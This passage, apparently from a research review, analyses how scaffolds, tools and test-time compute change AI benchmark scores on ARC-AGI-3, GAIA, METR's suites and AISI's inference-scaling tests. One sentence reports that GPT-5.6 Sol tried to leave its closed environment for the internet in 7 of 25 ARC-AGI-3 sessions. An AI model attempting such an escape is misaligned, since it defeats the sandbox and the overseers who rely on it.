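Programs are not the only way to a high score, however. Han and colleagues' scaffold reached 99% with images, notes and plain-language reasoning, and without having the model write a simulator. (Others have tried scaffolds that rewrite themselves during play, as Karten, in *Continual Harness*, did on the same games.)

### Claude Opus 5 with a computer

Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with an official score of 30.16%, the record at the time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the testing window was short and that the foundation ran only the "high" reasoning setting. Within weeks, several groups reported nearly perfect scores for the same model on the public games, where its official score was 40.7%.

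Jeremy Berman, a developer, gave Opus 5 a session in Claude Code, one command for making moves and a log of the game so far. His instructions included no strategy for ARC-AGI-3, according to 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese press report on his results. Opus 5 finished 24 of the 25 games and scored 96.2%. It wrote 269 programs, including a parser for every game, a search function for 23 of them and a working simulator for nine. The run cost $540. In the same setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% and used about three times as many actions. In 7 of its 25 sessions, it tried to get out of its closed environment and onto the internet.

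In August, NVIDIA reported a score of 100% with AVO, an agent system it first built to speed up code for its chips. AVO stores what it learned outside the context window, and a supervising component steps in when the main agent gets stuck. It completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, reading the boards as text. Han and colleagues also reached 100% with Opus 5, in 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for their human reference.

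NVIDIA claims in its headline that its system took Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". That is misleading because, as the company acknowledges further down, the reasoning setting and much else also differed, so the numbers don't directly measure what AVO contributed. In addition, the 30% comes from the semi-private games, and the gap between comparable scores is closer to 60 points than 70. That is still very large, but all these systems score between 96% and 100%, so the benchmark can't show which of their features matter most.

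Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* also claims that an ordinary scaffold is enough. Strands makes a toolkit for building agents and says it used the same minimal scaffold as its customers. But the code it shows loads a set of tools named after PRO-LONG and keeps the same kind of log, so the setup draws heavily on the work of researchers who had already been studying these games. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, departed further from the test's purpose. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% there after GPT-5.6 had written manuals for it to learn from, so its score is weak evidence of how well it handles an unfamiliar game.

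### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

ARC Prize had argued from the start that scaffolds built for these games would not generalise. Before the launch, it hired researchers to design scaffolds using three public games, then tested them on the rest. In a version of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen games.

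The example doesn't establish that the designers had overfitted to the games they knew. TR87 is not one of the three games that the paper lists as available to them, so by the paper's account the scaffold succeeded on one unfamiliar game, TR87, and failed on another, BP35. This is good evidence that a scaffold can help completely on one task and not at all on a similar one, but much weaker evidence of overfitting. Opus 5 has since completed every public game, including BP35, in Han and colleagues' scaffold, so Opus 4.6 may have lacked something that the Duke scaffold couldn't supply.

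The concern about familiarity is still reasonable for the scores near 100%. Apart from ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra, they all come from games that anyone could study, and many come from companies with products to promote. It is also unclear whether the public games are easier or harder than the hidden ones. They are easier according to the launch paper but harder according to ARC Prize's testing policy. The official scores of Opus 5 (40.7% public, 30.2% semi-private) and GPT-5.6 Sol (13.3% and 7.8%) fit the launch paper better.

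A model can also become familiar with the puzzle format through training. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5.

Results on other benchmarks are mixed. Fox and colleagues also tried their log on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a single run can take more than 10,000 actions and death is final. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would go on to win. When the log was kept across five consecutive games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. Kimi K3 scored 11.3% with it and 5.1% without. The log helped only a little in the first game, when there were no earlier games to learn from.

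Removing tools can also make almost no difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 tasks. The model passed 35 or 36 of them with the usual tools, and between 34 and 37 without the file-editing tools, without the shell (the command line), or with a version of Claude Code a year older. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also never removed all the tools at once, and a model without editing tools can still edit files through the shell. The results differ from those on ARC-AGI-3 probably because a second way of doing the same thing adds little, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 log supplied information that the model had no other way to recover.

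### Added capability or a removed handicap?

OpenAI objected that the original test put GPT-5.6 Sol in a situation it hadn't been trained for. The company trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. It recommends that anyone comparing models use the same settings. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its technical point is supported by ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra, which used games that OpenAI could not have tuned its settings to.

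ARC Prize had left such features out on purpose. It wants to compare models from different companies under one interface, and it believes that a truly general intelligence should decide for itself what to write down. It also worries that a custom scaffold measures the ingenuity of its designer. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, one of ARC Prize's founders, told OpenAI that scaffolds made for the benchmark remain off limits, but that general settings open to every customer are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

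The handicap view seems mostly right for retained reasoning and compaction. The changes gave the model no new information about the games, and they made it faster, cheaper and more successful. They also fit ARC Prize's aim of testing people and machines under the same conditions, since a human player remembers what she was planning a moment ago.

That argument doesn't extend to a code interpreter or a perfect archive of every frame. ARC Prize's human testers had neither. When ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG scaffold, the model wrote maze solvers and models of moving guards, and ARC Prize described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. OpenAI's point about training is weaker here too. Developers do train models to write and run code, but Fox and colleagues added the log of every board from outside.

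The two views matter less to someone who wants to know what a deployed system can do. The 13.3% result was a case of under-elicitation, because both settings were already a normal part of OpenAI's products. Anyone who used GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex had the stronger setup without building anything.

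## How much the choice of scaffold changes results for the same model

The successful scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 gave models memory and tools that the official one lacked. Most scaffolds in everyday use already provide both and differ mainly in how they organise the work, such as whether the model writes a plan before it acts and whether anything checks its answer. Several groups have run the same model in different scaffolds on the same tasks to measure how much these choices matter. Their results range from a gap of nearly 48 percentage points to no detectable difference.

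### The main designs

Suppose a model has to find the population of the town where the author of a certain novel was born.

**ReAct** (short for "reasoning and acting") is the basic agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, with no separate planning or checking. For example, it might search for the novel, then open a page about the author, then look up the town.

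In the **planner-then-executor** scaffold, the model first writes a complete plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. The scaffold has no step for revising the plan, even if a website the plan relies on turns out not to mention the author's birthplace.

In a **planner-actor-rater** scaffold, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out and submits an answer, and a rater accepts the answer or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again. The same model can play all three roles under different instructions.

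METR's **Triframe** checks each action instead of the finished answer. Before every step, one instance of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action.

As METR describes them, Codex and Claude Code both run a simple main loop. Codex is much like ReAct with a better tool for editing files, while Claude Code also lets the model start subagents (separate instances with their own prompts) to search code or plan the next steps. Both give the model far longer instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each tuned their product for their own models.

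### A preregistered comparison on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The experiment ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Level 2.

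| Model | ReAct | Planner-then-executor | Planner-actor-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 24.5 (22.5) | 50.7 (42.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 71.0 (59.7) | 74.4 (62.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 82.4 (65.5) | 83.7 (69.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 86.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 77.9 |

The numbers in brackets include failed runs as wrong answers, and the main numbers exclude them. These 314 runs, all in the two scaffolds with a planner, failed because Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's own software library didn't recognise. Counting them all as wrong cuts the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14, while counting them all as correct raises it to about 31. The true gap is probably somewhat below 28, because the error tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long history, and long runs are more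 common on hard questions.

A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects both the tools and how the work was organised. On Level 2, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per question, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. The extra calls could reflect poor planning, but browsing page by page also takes more calls than running a search.

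The two scaffolds with a planner had identical tools, so the comparison between them is fairer. Scores for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 differed by only 1 to 4 points between the two, which could be due to chance. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini scored 11 points lower. On the easier questions, Haiku also scored only 23% with a fixed plan, compared with 46% in ReAct. A weak model may write a poor plan and then stick to it, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

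Starace had intended to leave the models' reasoning on, but switched it off because costs were unpredictable in pilot runs. Switching it off keeps the comparison fair but makes the results less representative of normal use. A separate planning step may help a model more when it can't reason at length before acting.

Planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct for the three Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5, and Starace concludes that the benefit depends on the model's family. Differences in the tools could also explain this result. The search tool uses the developer's own search service where there is one, so replacing the browser was a different change for each company's models.

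### METR's null result

METR tested whether it was underestimating models by not running them in the products that programmers use. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In February 2026 it compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe.

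METR checked whether the differences could be due to chance using a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better but isn't statistically significant. Earlier trials with other Claude and GPT models had shown no major improvement either.

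The baselines were fairly strong, because METR compared each product with whichever of its two scaffolds appeared to work better for the product's model. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct, the simpler design, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, the more elaborate one. These results fit poorly with Starace's conclusion about model families.

METR suggests that the products did no better because people normally use them interactively, while its tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to accept it. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

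METR also gives reasons the products might do better than its test indicates. It describes its versions of them as "rough around the edges" and thinks extra instructions not to give up early could help moderately. It tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better, though it doubts that switching would more than double the time horizon. A shortage of tokens probably did not limit the products' results, because quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the preliminary result.

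Some critics had argued that METR was understating the state of the art by leaving out Claude Code and Codex, but they corrected themselves when they learned of these tests. They also complained that METR has too few tasks that recent models complete about half the time, which are the tasks that mostly determine the time horizon. That complaint still applies, and one METR researcher agrees that it is a problem. The tests are therefore good evidence that neither product has a very large advantage on tasks of this kind, but METR could easily have missed a moderate one.

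### Cost, and scaffolds tied to one benchmark

A scaffold can also change the cost of reaching a given score. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on a range of agent tasks. The leaderboard typically runs each model in two scaffolds, one made for the benchmark and a general one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

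In the most extreme cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with progress in running AI models, which they say cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year. By that measure, changing the scaffold can be worth two years of progress. But the hundredfold difference is between the best results for the money in each scaffold, which may come from a cheap model in one and an expensive model in the other, so the models could account for some of it.

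The general scaffold is also a weak baseline for some tasks. In figures that Zhang and colleagues collected from the same leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 46% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for coding, and 12% with the general one. The gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to this baseline. They also found that the benefit of a specialist scaffold often depends on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, one consistently made models cheaper and more accurate, but on GAIA it helped some models and hurt others.

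They then asked whether scaffolds or models explain more of the variation in scores. This is difficult to determine because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Suppose scaffold A runs only on a test where most models score 80%, and scaffold B only on one where most score 30%. A simple statistical model could attribute the 50-point difference to scaffold A when it comes from the easier test.

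To reduce this confound, Gundlach and colleagues first predicted accuracy from cost and benchmark alone, which explained about 52% of the variance. Adding the identity of the scaffold to this baseline improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

That ranking is less secure than it sounds. Because most specialist scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, the calculation can give scaffolds a different effect on each one. It gives each model only one effect for all benchmarks, even though models have different strengths. Controlling for cost may also hide part of what a better model contributes, since better models often cost more. (Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the researchers' guidance.)

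Running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks would avoid the confound. Some newer benchmarks make this easier. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 investment-banking tasks in a framework that keeps tasks, models and scaffolds separate, so researchers can swap any of them. The best of the nine models tested failed nearly half of the grading criteria, which leaves plenty of room for a better scaffold to raise scores.

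### Splitting the variance between model and scaffold

Zhang and colleagues did run every combination of three models and three scaffolds, in the experiment that showed how much an uplift depends on the baseline. To compare the effect of scaffolds with that of models, the researchers calculated two averages:

- **Scaffold variance.** They took the variance of each model's three scores across the scaffolds and averaged it over the models. The result was 18.5 squared percentage points.
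- **Model variance.** They took the variance of the three models' scores within each scaffold and averaged it over the scaffolds. The result was 2.4.

The scaffold variance is 7.8 times as large. Both averages include an *interaction*, which is the extent to which a scaffold helps some models more than others. Separating it out gives

total variance = variance of scaffold averages + variance of model averages + interaction

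With the published scores, this comes to 19.0 ≈ 16.7 + 0.6 + 1.8, with a small difference from rounding. The scaffold alone accounts for nearly 90% of the total.

These shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds the experiment included. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the model variance was bound to be small. Adding a fourth model that scored 40% in every scaffold would make the model variance nearly five times the scaffold variance. Removing the minimal scaffold lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3.

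Zhang and colleagues also count how often changing the scaffold reverses the ranking of two models, and find six reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

The paper limits its claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and says that the ratio of 7.8 is not universal. The experiment shows that when the leading models are nearly tied on such tasks, a difference in scaffold can easily decide which one comes out ahead, but not that scaffolds matter more than models in general.

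### Which features help

Comparing whole scaffolds doesn't show which of their features matter. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added features one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. They tested each version on ProgramBench, where the model must write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one, which it can run. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, relative to the minimal scaffold.

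| Feature added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All features together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

A to-do list helped slightly. General subagents with roles such as "architecture design" and "test generation" lowered both models' scores, so delegation helped only when the roles suited the task.

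Summarizing the history is better than deleting it but worse than keeping it. Compaction raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, where the alternative was to delete the oldest messages. On ProgramBench, where compression did harm, the model could probably have kept most of what the scaffold removed. Prompts in the minimal scaffold averaged roughly 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek, well below the 350,000-token budget that Hu and colleagues set for compression.

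The full scaffold seems to help partly by changing how much the model investigates before it writes code. When Qwen had to reproduce jq, a tool for processing data, it ran the original program 133 times in the minimal scaffold and passed 25% of the tests. In the full scaffold it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. For calcurse, a calendar program, Qwen ran the original only 3 times in the minimal scaffold and passed 62%, compared with 45 times and 75% in the full one. These are two selected cases, but the first shows that a scaffold can improve results without making the model investigate more.

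### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Elaborate scaffolds might be unnecessary for a stronger model if it can plan, check its work and recover from errors without help. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full coding product, on five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength.

On bug-fixing tasks, the advantage of the more complex scaffold mostly shrank as models got stronger. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, a change of only about ten problems out of 300. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and barely helped the strongest (34.3% compared with 33.7%). The strongest model still failed about two thirds of the problems, so the gap didn't shrink because of a ceiling on scores. Public leaderboard results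 for Claude models show a similar decline.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Results were similar on GitTaskBench, where models use existing code repositories to solve practical problems. Fixing a bug usually means changing a few functions, whereas a ProgramBench task can require tens of thousands of lines of new code. Hu and colleagues also note that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug-fixing tasks. As in the GAIA experiment, the models ran with reasoning off, so the results may overstate how much they need a scaffold in normal use.

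Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but rejects the prediction. With failed runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on Level 1 did shrink as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap, at 28 points, compared with 26 for Haiku and 22 for Sonnet.

But the large Level 2 gaps for Sonnet and Opus come from the comparison with ReAct, which had different tools. The two scaffolds with the same tools differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 or 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. For the Claude models, this cleaner comparison supports the prediction that Starace rejected. Gemini's 11-point difference is an exception, so the evidence doesn't establish a general rule.

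Models might also benefit most from scaffolds they were trained in. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ten long tasks in its own scaffold and in toolkits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the paper's scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's toolkit, while GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points from OpenAI's. The paper suggests that Anthropic optimised the model and toolkit for each other, but doesn't test this. Two models from other companies, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also gained 9 to 11 points in Anthropic's toolkit. Their developers may have trained them for it, as the paper suggests, or it may suit them better than the paper's scaffold.

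Three studies compared Claude Opus 4.5 in closely related Anthropic scaffolds with the same model in other scaffolds. With Anthropic's scaffold, it scored 20.5 points higher on AgencyBench and 9.5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, but showed no clear gain in METR's test. Joint training can't explain this variation by itself, since the model had the same training each time. The variation is probably due in part to the baselines, because each study compared Anthropic's scaffold with a different alternative. The user's role may also matter. On AgencyBench, a simulated user tells the model which requirements it has missed and lets it try again, which is closer to how people use Claude Code than METR's unattended tasks are. Some of the 20.5-point gain may also be luck, since the AgencyBench comparison used only ten tasks.

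Task length probably matters too, because a long task gives a model more chances to lose track of its goal or build on an early mistake. But length can't be the whole explanation, since METR's suite also includes tasks that take people hours.

Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will still need good scaffolds, because a model sees only what the scaffold puts in its prompt and the scaffold determines what happens after an error. They also point out that coding scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved. They are right that models depend on scaffolds for memory, but a capable model with a command line can keep its own notes and run its own tests. The growth in complexity is weaker evidence, because companies add features for many reasons besides performance, such as convenience and control over permissions. Simpler scaffolds also sometimes perform better. Zhang and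 colleagues themselves cite a report from Vercel, a web-hosting company, that cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

The results so far fit a simpler pattern, though there isn't enough evidence to be confident in it. A scaffold helps most when a model is strong enough to use the extra structure but still needs it. On a fixed set of tasks, the benefit would first rise and then fall as models improve, as it did for the DeepSeek models on bug fixing. On harder tasks, the benefit would peak with later models. If this is right, OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench should shrink over the next few generations of models and reappear on harder tasks. An evaluator who finds that the scaffold makes little difference on tasks a model already does well should therefore not assume the same about tasks at the edge of its ability.

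## Longer runs, repeated attempts and search

A user can get better results from the same model and scaffold by increasing *test-time compute*, the computation a system uses while it works on a task. In the notation B(M, H, b), this means raising b alone.

Suppose someone has ten million tokens to spend on getting a model to prove a theorem. They could spend them in three main ways:

- **One longer run.** The model keeps working on the same proof, builds on what it has already found and corrects its mistakes.
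- **Repeated attempts.** The model starts from scratch ten times with a million tokens each, and no attempt can draw on another. A person or a program then picks one of the ten proofs.
- **Search.** The system generates several possible first steps, drops those that look unpromising, extends the others, and repeats this until it has a complete proof.

Agents such as Claude Code can fit more than one of these categories, because within one run they can abandon an approach, return to an earlier idea or hand part of the work to subagents.

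### Repeated attempts and the problem of choosing

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent try, the chance of at least one right answer in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

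The formula holds for a single task, but applying it to a benchmark average can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model scores 5% because it solves half the tasks 10% of the time and can't solve the other half at all. With fifty attempts at each task, it will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so pass@50 is about 50%.

The user also has to find the right answer among the 50. If s is the probability that the selector picks a correct answer when there is at least one, then

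usable success rate = s × pass@k

If the tests catch every wrong program, s = 1 and the user gets a correct program 92% of the time. With s = 0.5, that falls to 46%. Picking at random from the 50 attempts succeeds 5% of the time, the same as making a single attempt.

More attempts also produce more wrong answers that the selector might pick, so s can fall as k grows. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If fifty attempts contain on average 2.5 correct answers and 47.5 wrong ones, the checker accepts on average 2.25 correct answers and 4.75 wrong ones. Picking one of the accepted answers at random gives a correct one about 32% of the time. Five thousand attempts would still give 32%, although pass@k would be practically 100%. A checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers would raise the success rate for 50 attempts to about 78%.

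Current agents have trouble choosing the best of their own attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts, by about half on average. When the models had to choose among their own attempts, they consistently scored below pass@k and sometimes did worse with more attempts. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked less well than letting each model judge its own attempts.

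Majority voting works if the wrong answers are scattered, but if one wrong answer turns up in 20% of attempts and the right one in 5%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) found that voting levelled off or fluctuated in several settings as the number of solutions grew, while a method that tried to disprove the claims in each solution improved more steadily. (The next section covers voting among different models.) Using a trained model to score the answers can fail in a similar way. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), drawing more candidates hardly helped when the scoring model's ratings had almost no effective correlation with quality.

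### Searching among partial solutions

Search can take far less computation than repeated attempts when a system can check unfinished work. Suppose a task takes five steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. A complete attempt succeeds once in 32 tries on average, so a success takes about 160 steps. A system that can check and retry each step needs an average of two tries per step, or 10 steps in total.

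The saving depends on a reliable check at each step and a way to return to an earlier state. A checker that wrongly rejects a correct step can cut off the only route to a solution. Restoring an earlier state is easy for a program running in a closed environment but impossible once an email has been sent.

This helps explain why search has worked in some settings and not others. LATS, the tree-search scaffold, did well on short programming problems, where it could test its work, and models on ARC-AGI-3 could try out moves in their own simulators. But METR's attempts to improve GPT-4, which included adding a second model to choose among proposed actions, produced no statistically significant gain. The largest recent experiments on test-time compute have mostly used longer runs and repeated attempts.

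### Capability curves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran several of those experiments. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking exercises. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns in its own tests. Both older and newer models improved, but those released in November 2025 gained more. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

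AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. A *capability curve* plots performance against test-time compute. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do in that scaffold.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to software, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in a simple ReAct scaffold that summarised older material when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. It received each answer's score in half the runs and only an acknowledgement in the other half.

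The table shows how much the average score rose between each benchmark's usual budget and the largest budget tested. For the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro, the starting point is the top of the usual budget range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
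| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

AISI's July post gives a larger figure for software. Performance on TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22% up to 5 million. AISI doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The 22% is probably relative, because McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of only 11.9 points on that benchmark over a wider range of budgets. If the 25% is relative too, it amounts to about 13 points, since the models ended up solving about two thirds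 of the software tasks. Very little of the improvement on software would then have come after 10 million tokens.

Some of the measured gains would be hard for a user to obtain. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even when the model couldn't identify which one was correct and later replaced it with a wrong answer. A long run can therefore benefit from pass@k as separate attempts do. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-bench Pro didn't fall.

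Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing further submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. A programmer with good tests can provide this feedback, but someone asking an open research question usually can't.

HealthBench was the only benchmark on which every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. This fits HealthBench but can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and still gained 8 points from the larger budget without any feedback.

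More computation may still help after a curve flattens. The software ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, this rule ended at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs, while very few ran out of tokens. The models had apparently stopped finding new approaches, and a scaffold that prompted them to try different ones might have improved their results.

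A curve described as "still rising" may also be rising very slowly. McFadyen and colleagues use the term for any curve that, near the token limit, gains at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models on TerminalBench met this standard, although the last 2.7 million tokens added only 1.3 points on average. All ten models in AISI's hacking exercises also met it at 50 million tokens.

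Models differ in how well they use extra computation. In *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests judgments about scientific ideas, Claude models gained the most when the limit rose from 15 messages to 50, while GPT models tended to level off earlier. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), in which agents lay out electronic circuits, GLM-5.3 Flash hit the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra never did. The paper concludes that most of the agents could still benefit from more computation if they can turn feedback into verified improvements before the budget runs out.

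Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about long runs. In their tests, performance usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and some models failed tasks they had solved with a smaller budget. They call this an inherent limitation of longer runs, which seems too broad because their main experiment filled the model's context window with a growing history, up to about 128,000 tokens in the example they analyse most closely. AISI's scaffold began summarising at about that point. Li and colleagues found a similar plateau when agents summarised their progress, but they tested this on only two models and two kinds of task.

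### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. The scores below are percentages at the largest budget tested. A set of ten runs counts as a success if any of them is correct.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 tokens |
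| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |

Making many short attempts works well for answering questions, because a short attempt is often enough. But an agent that has to explore a large code base needs a long run to succeed at all, and splitting the budget into too many attempts leaves every one unfinished. Newer models also gained less from splitting it. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

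The HealthBench gain is probably too large, because the AI grader that scored the answers made substantial errors. These errors don't cancel out when the best of ten answers is taken, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do because the grader is too generous about as often as it is too harsh. That argument works for an average. The grader overrated about 17% of answers by more than 0.2 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, so an answer 0.2 below the pass mark would pass by mistake about 17% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 84% of the time. The errors cluster by question, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

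Choosing the best solution is easier when a program can score each one. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, asked whether an agent that keeps working on such a task improves faster than one that repeatedly starts again and keeps its best result. Their tasks included packing shapes tightly and making code run faster.

To compare tasks with different scoring scales, they used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. Suppose one person keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first person wins with probability n/(n + m). Under the Elo formula, this corresponds to a rating advantage of

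400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Ten times as many attempts are therefore always worth 400 points, whatever the task, as long as ties are negligible.

Liu and colleagues ran four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing was better than starting again. On the pooled results, all four were still improving at the largest budgets, but by less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so fresh attempts would have improved the result faster.

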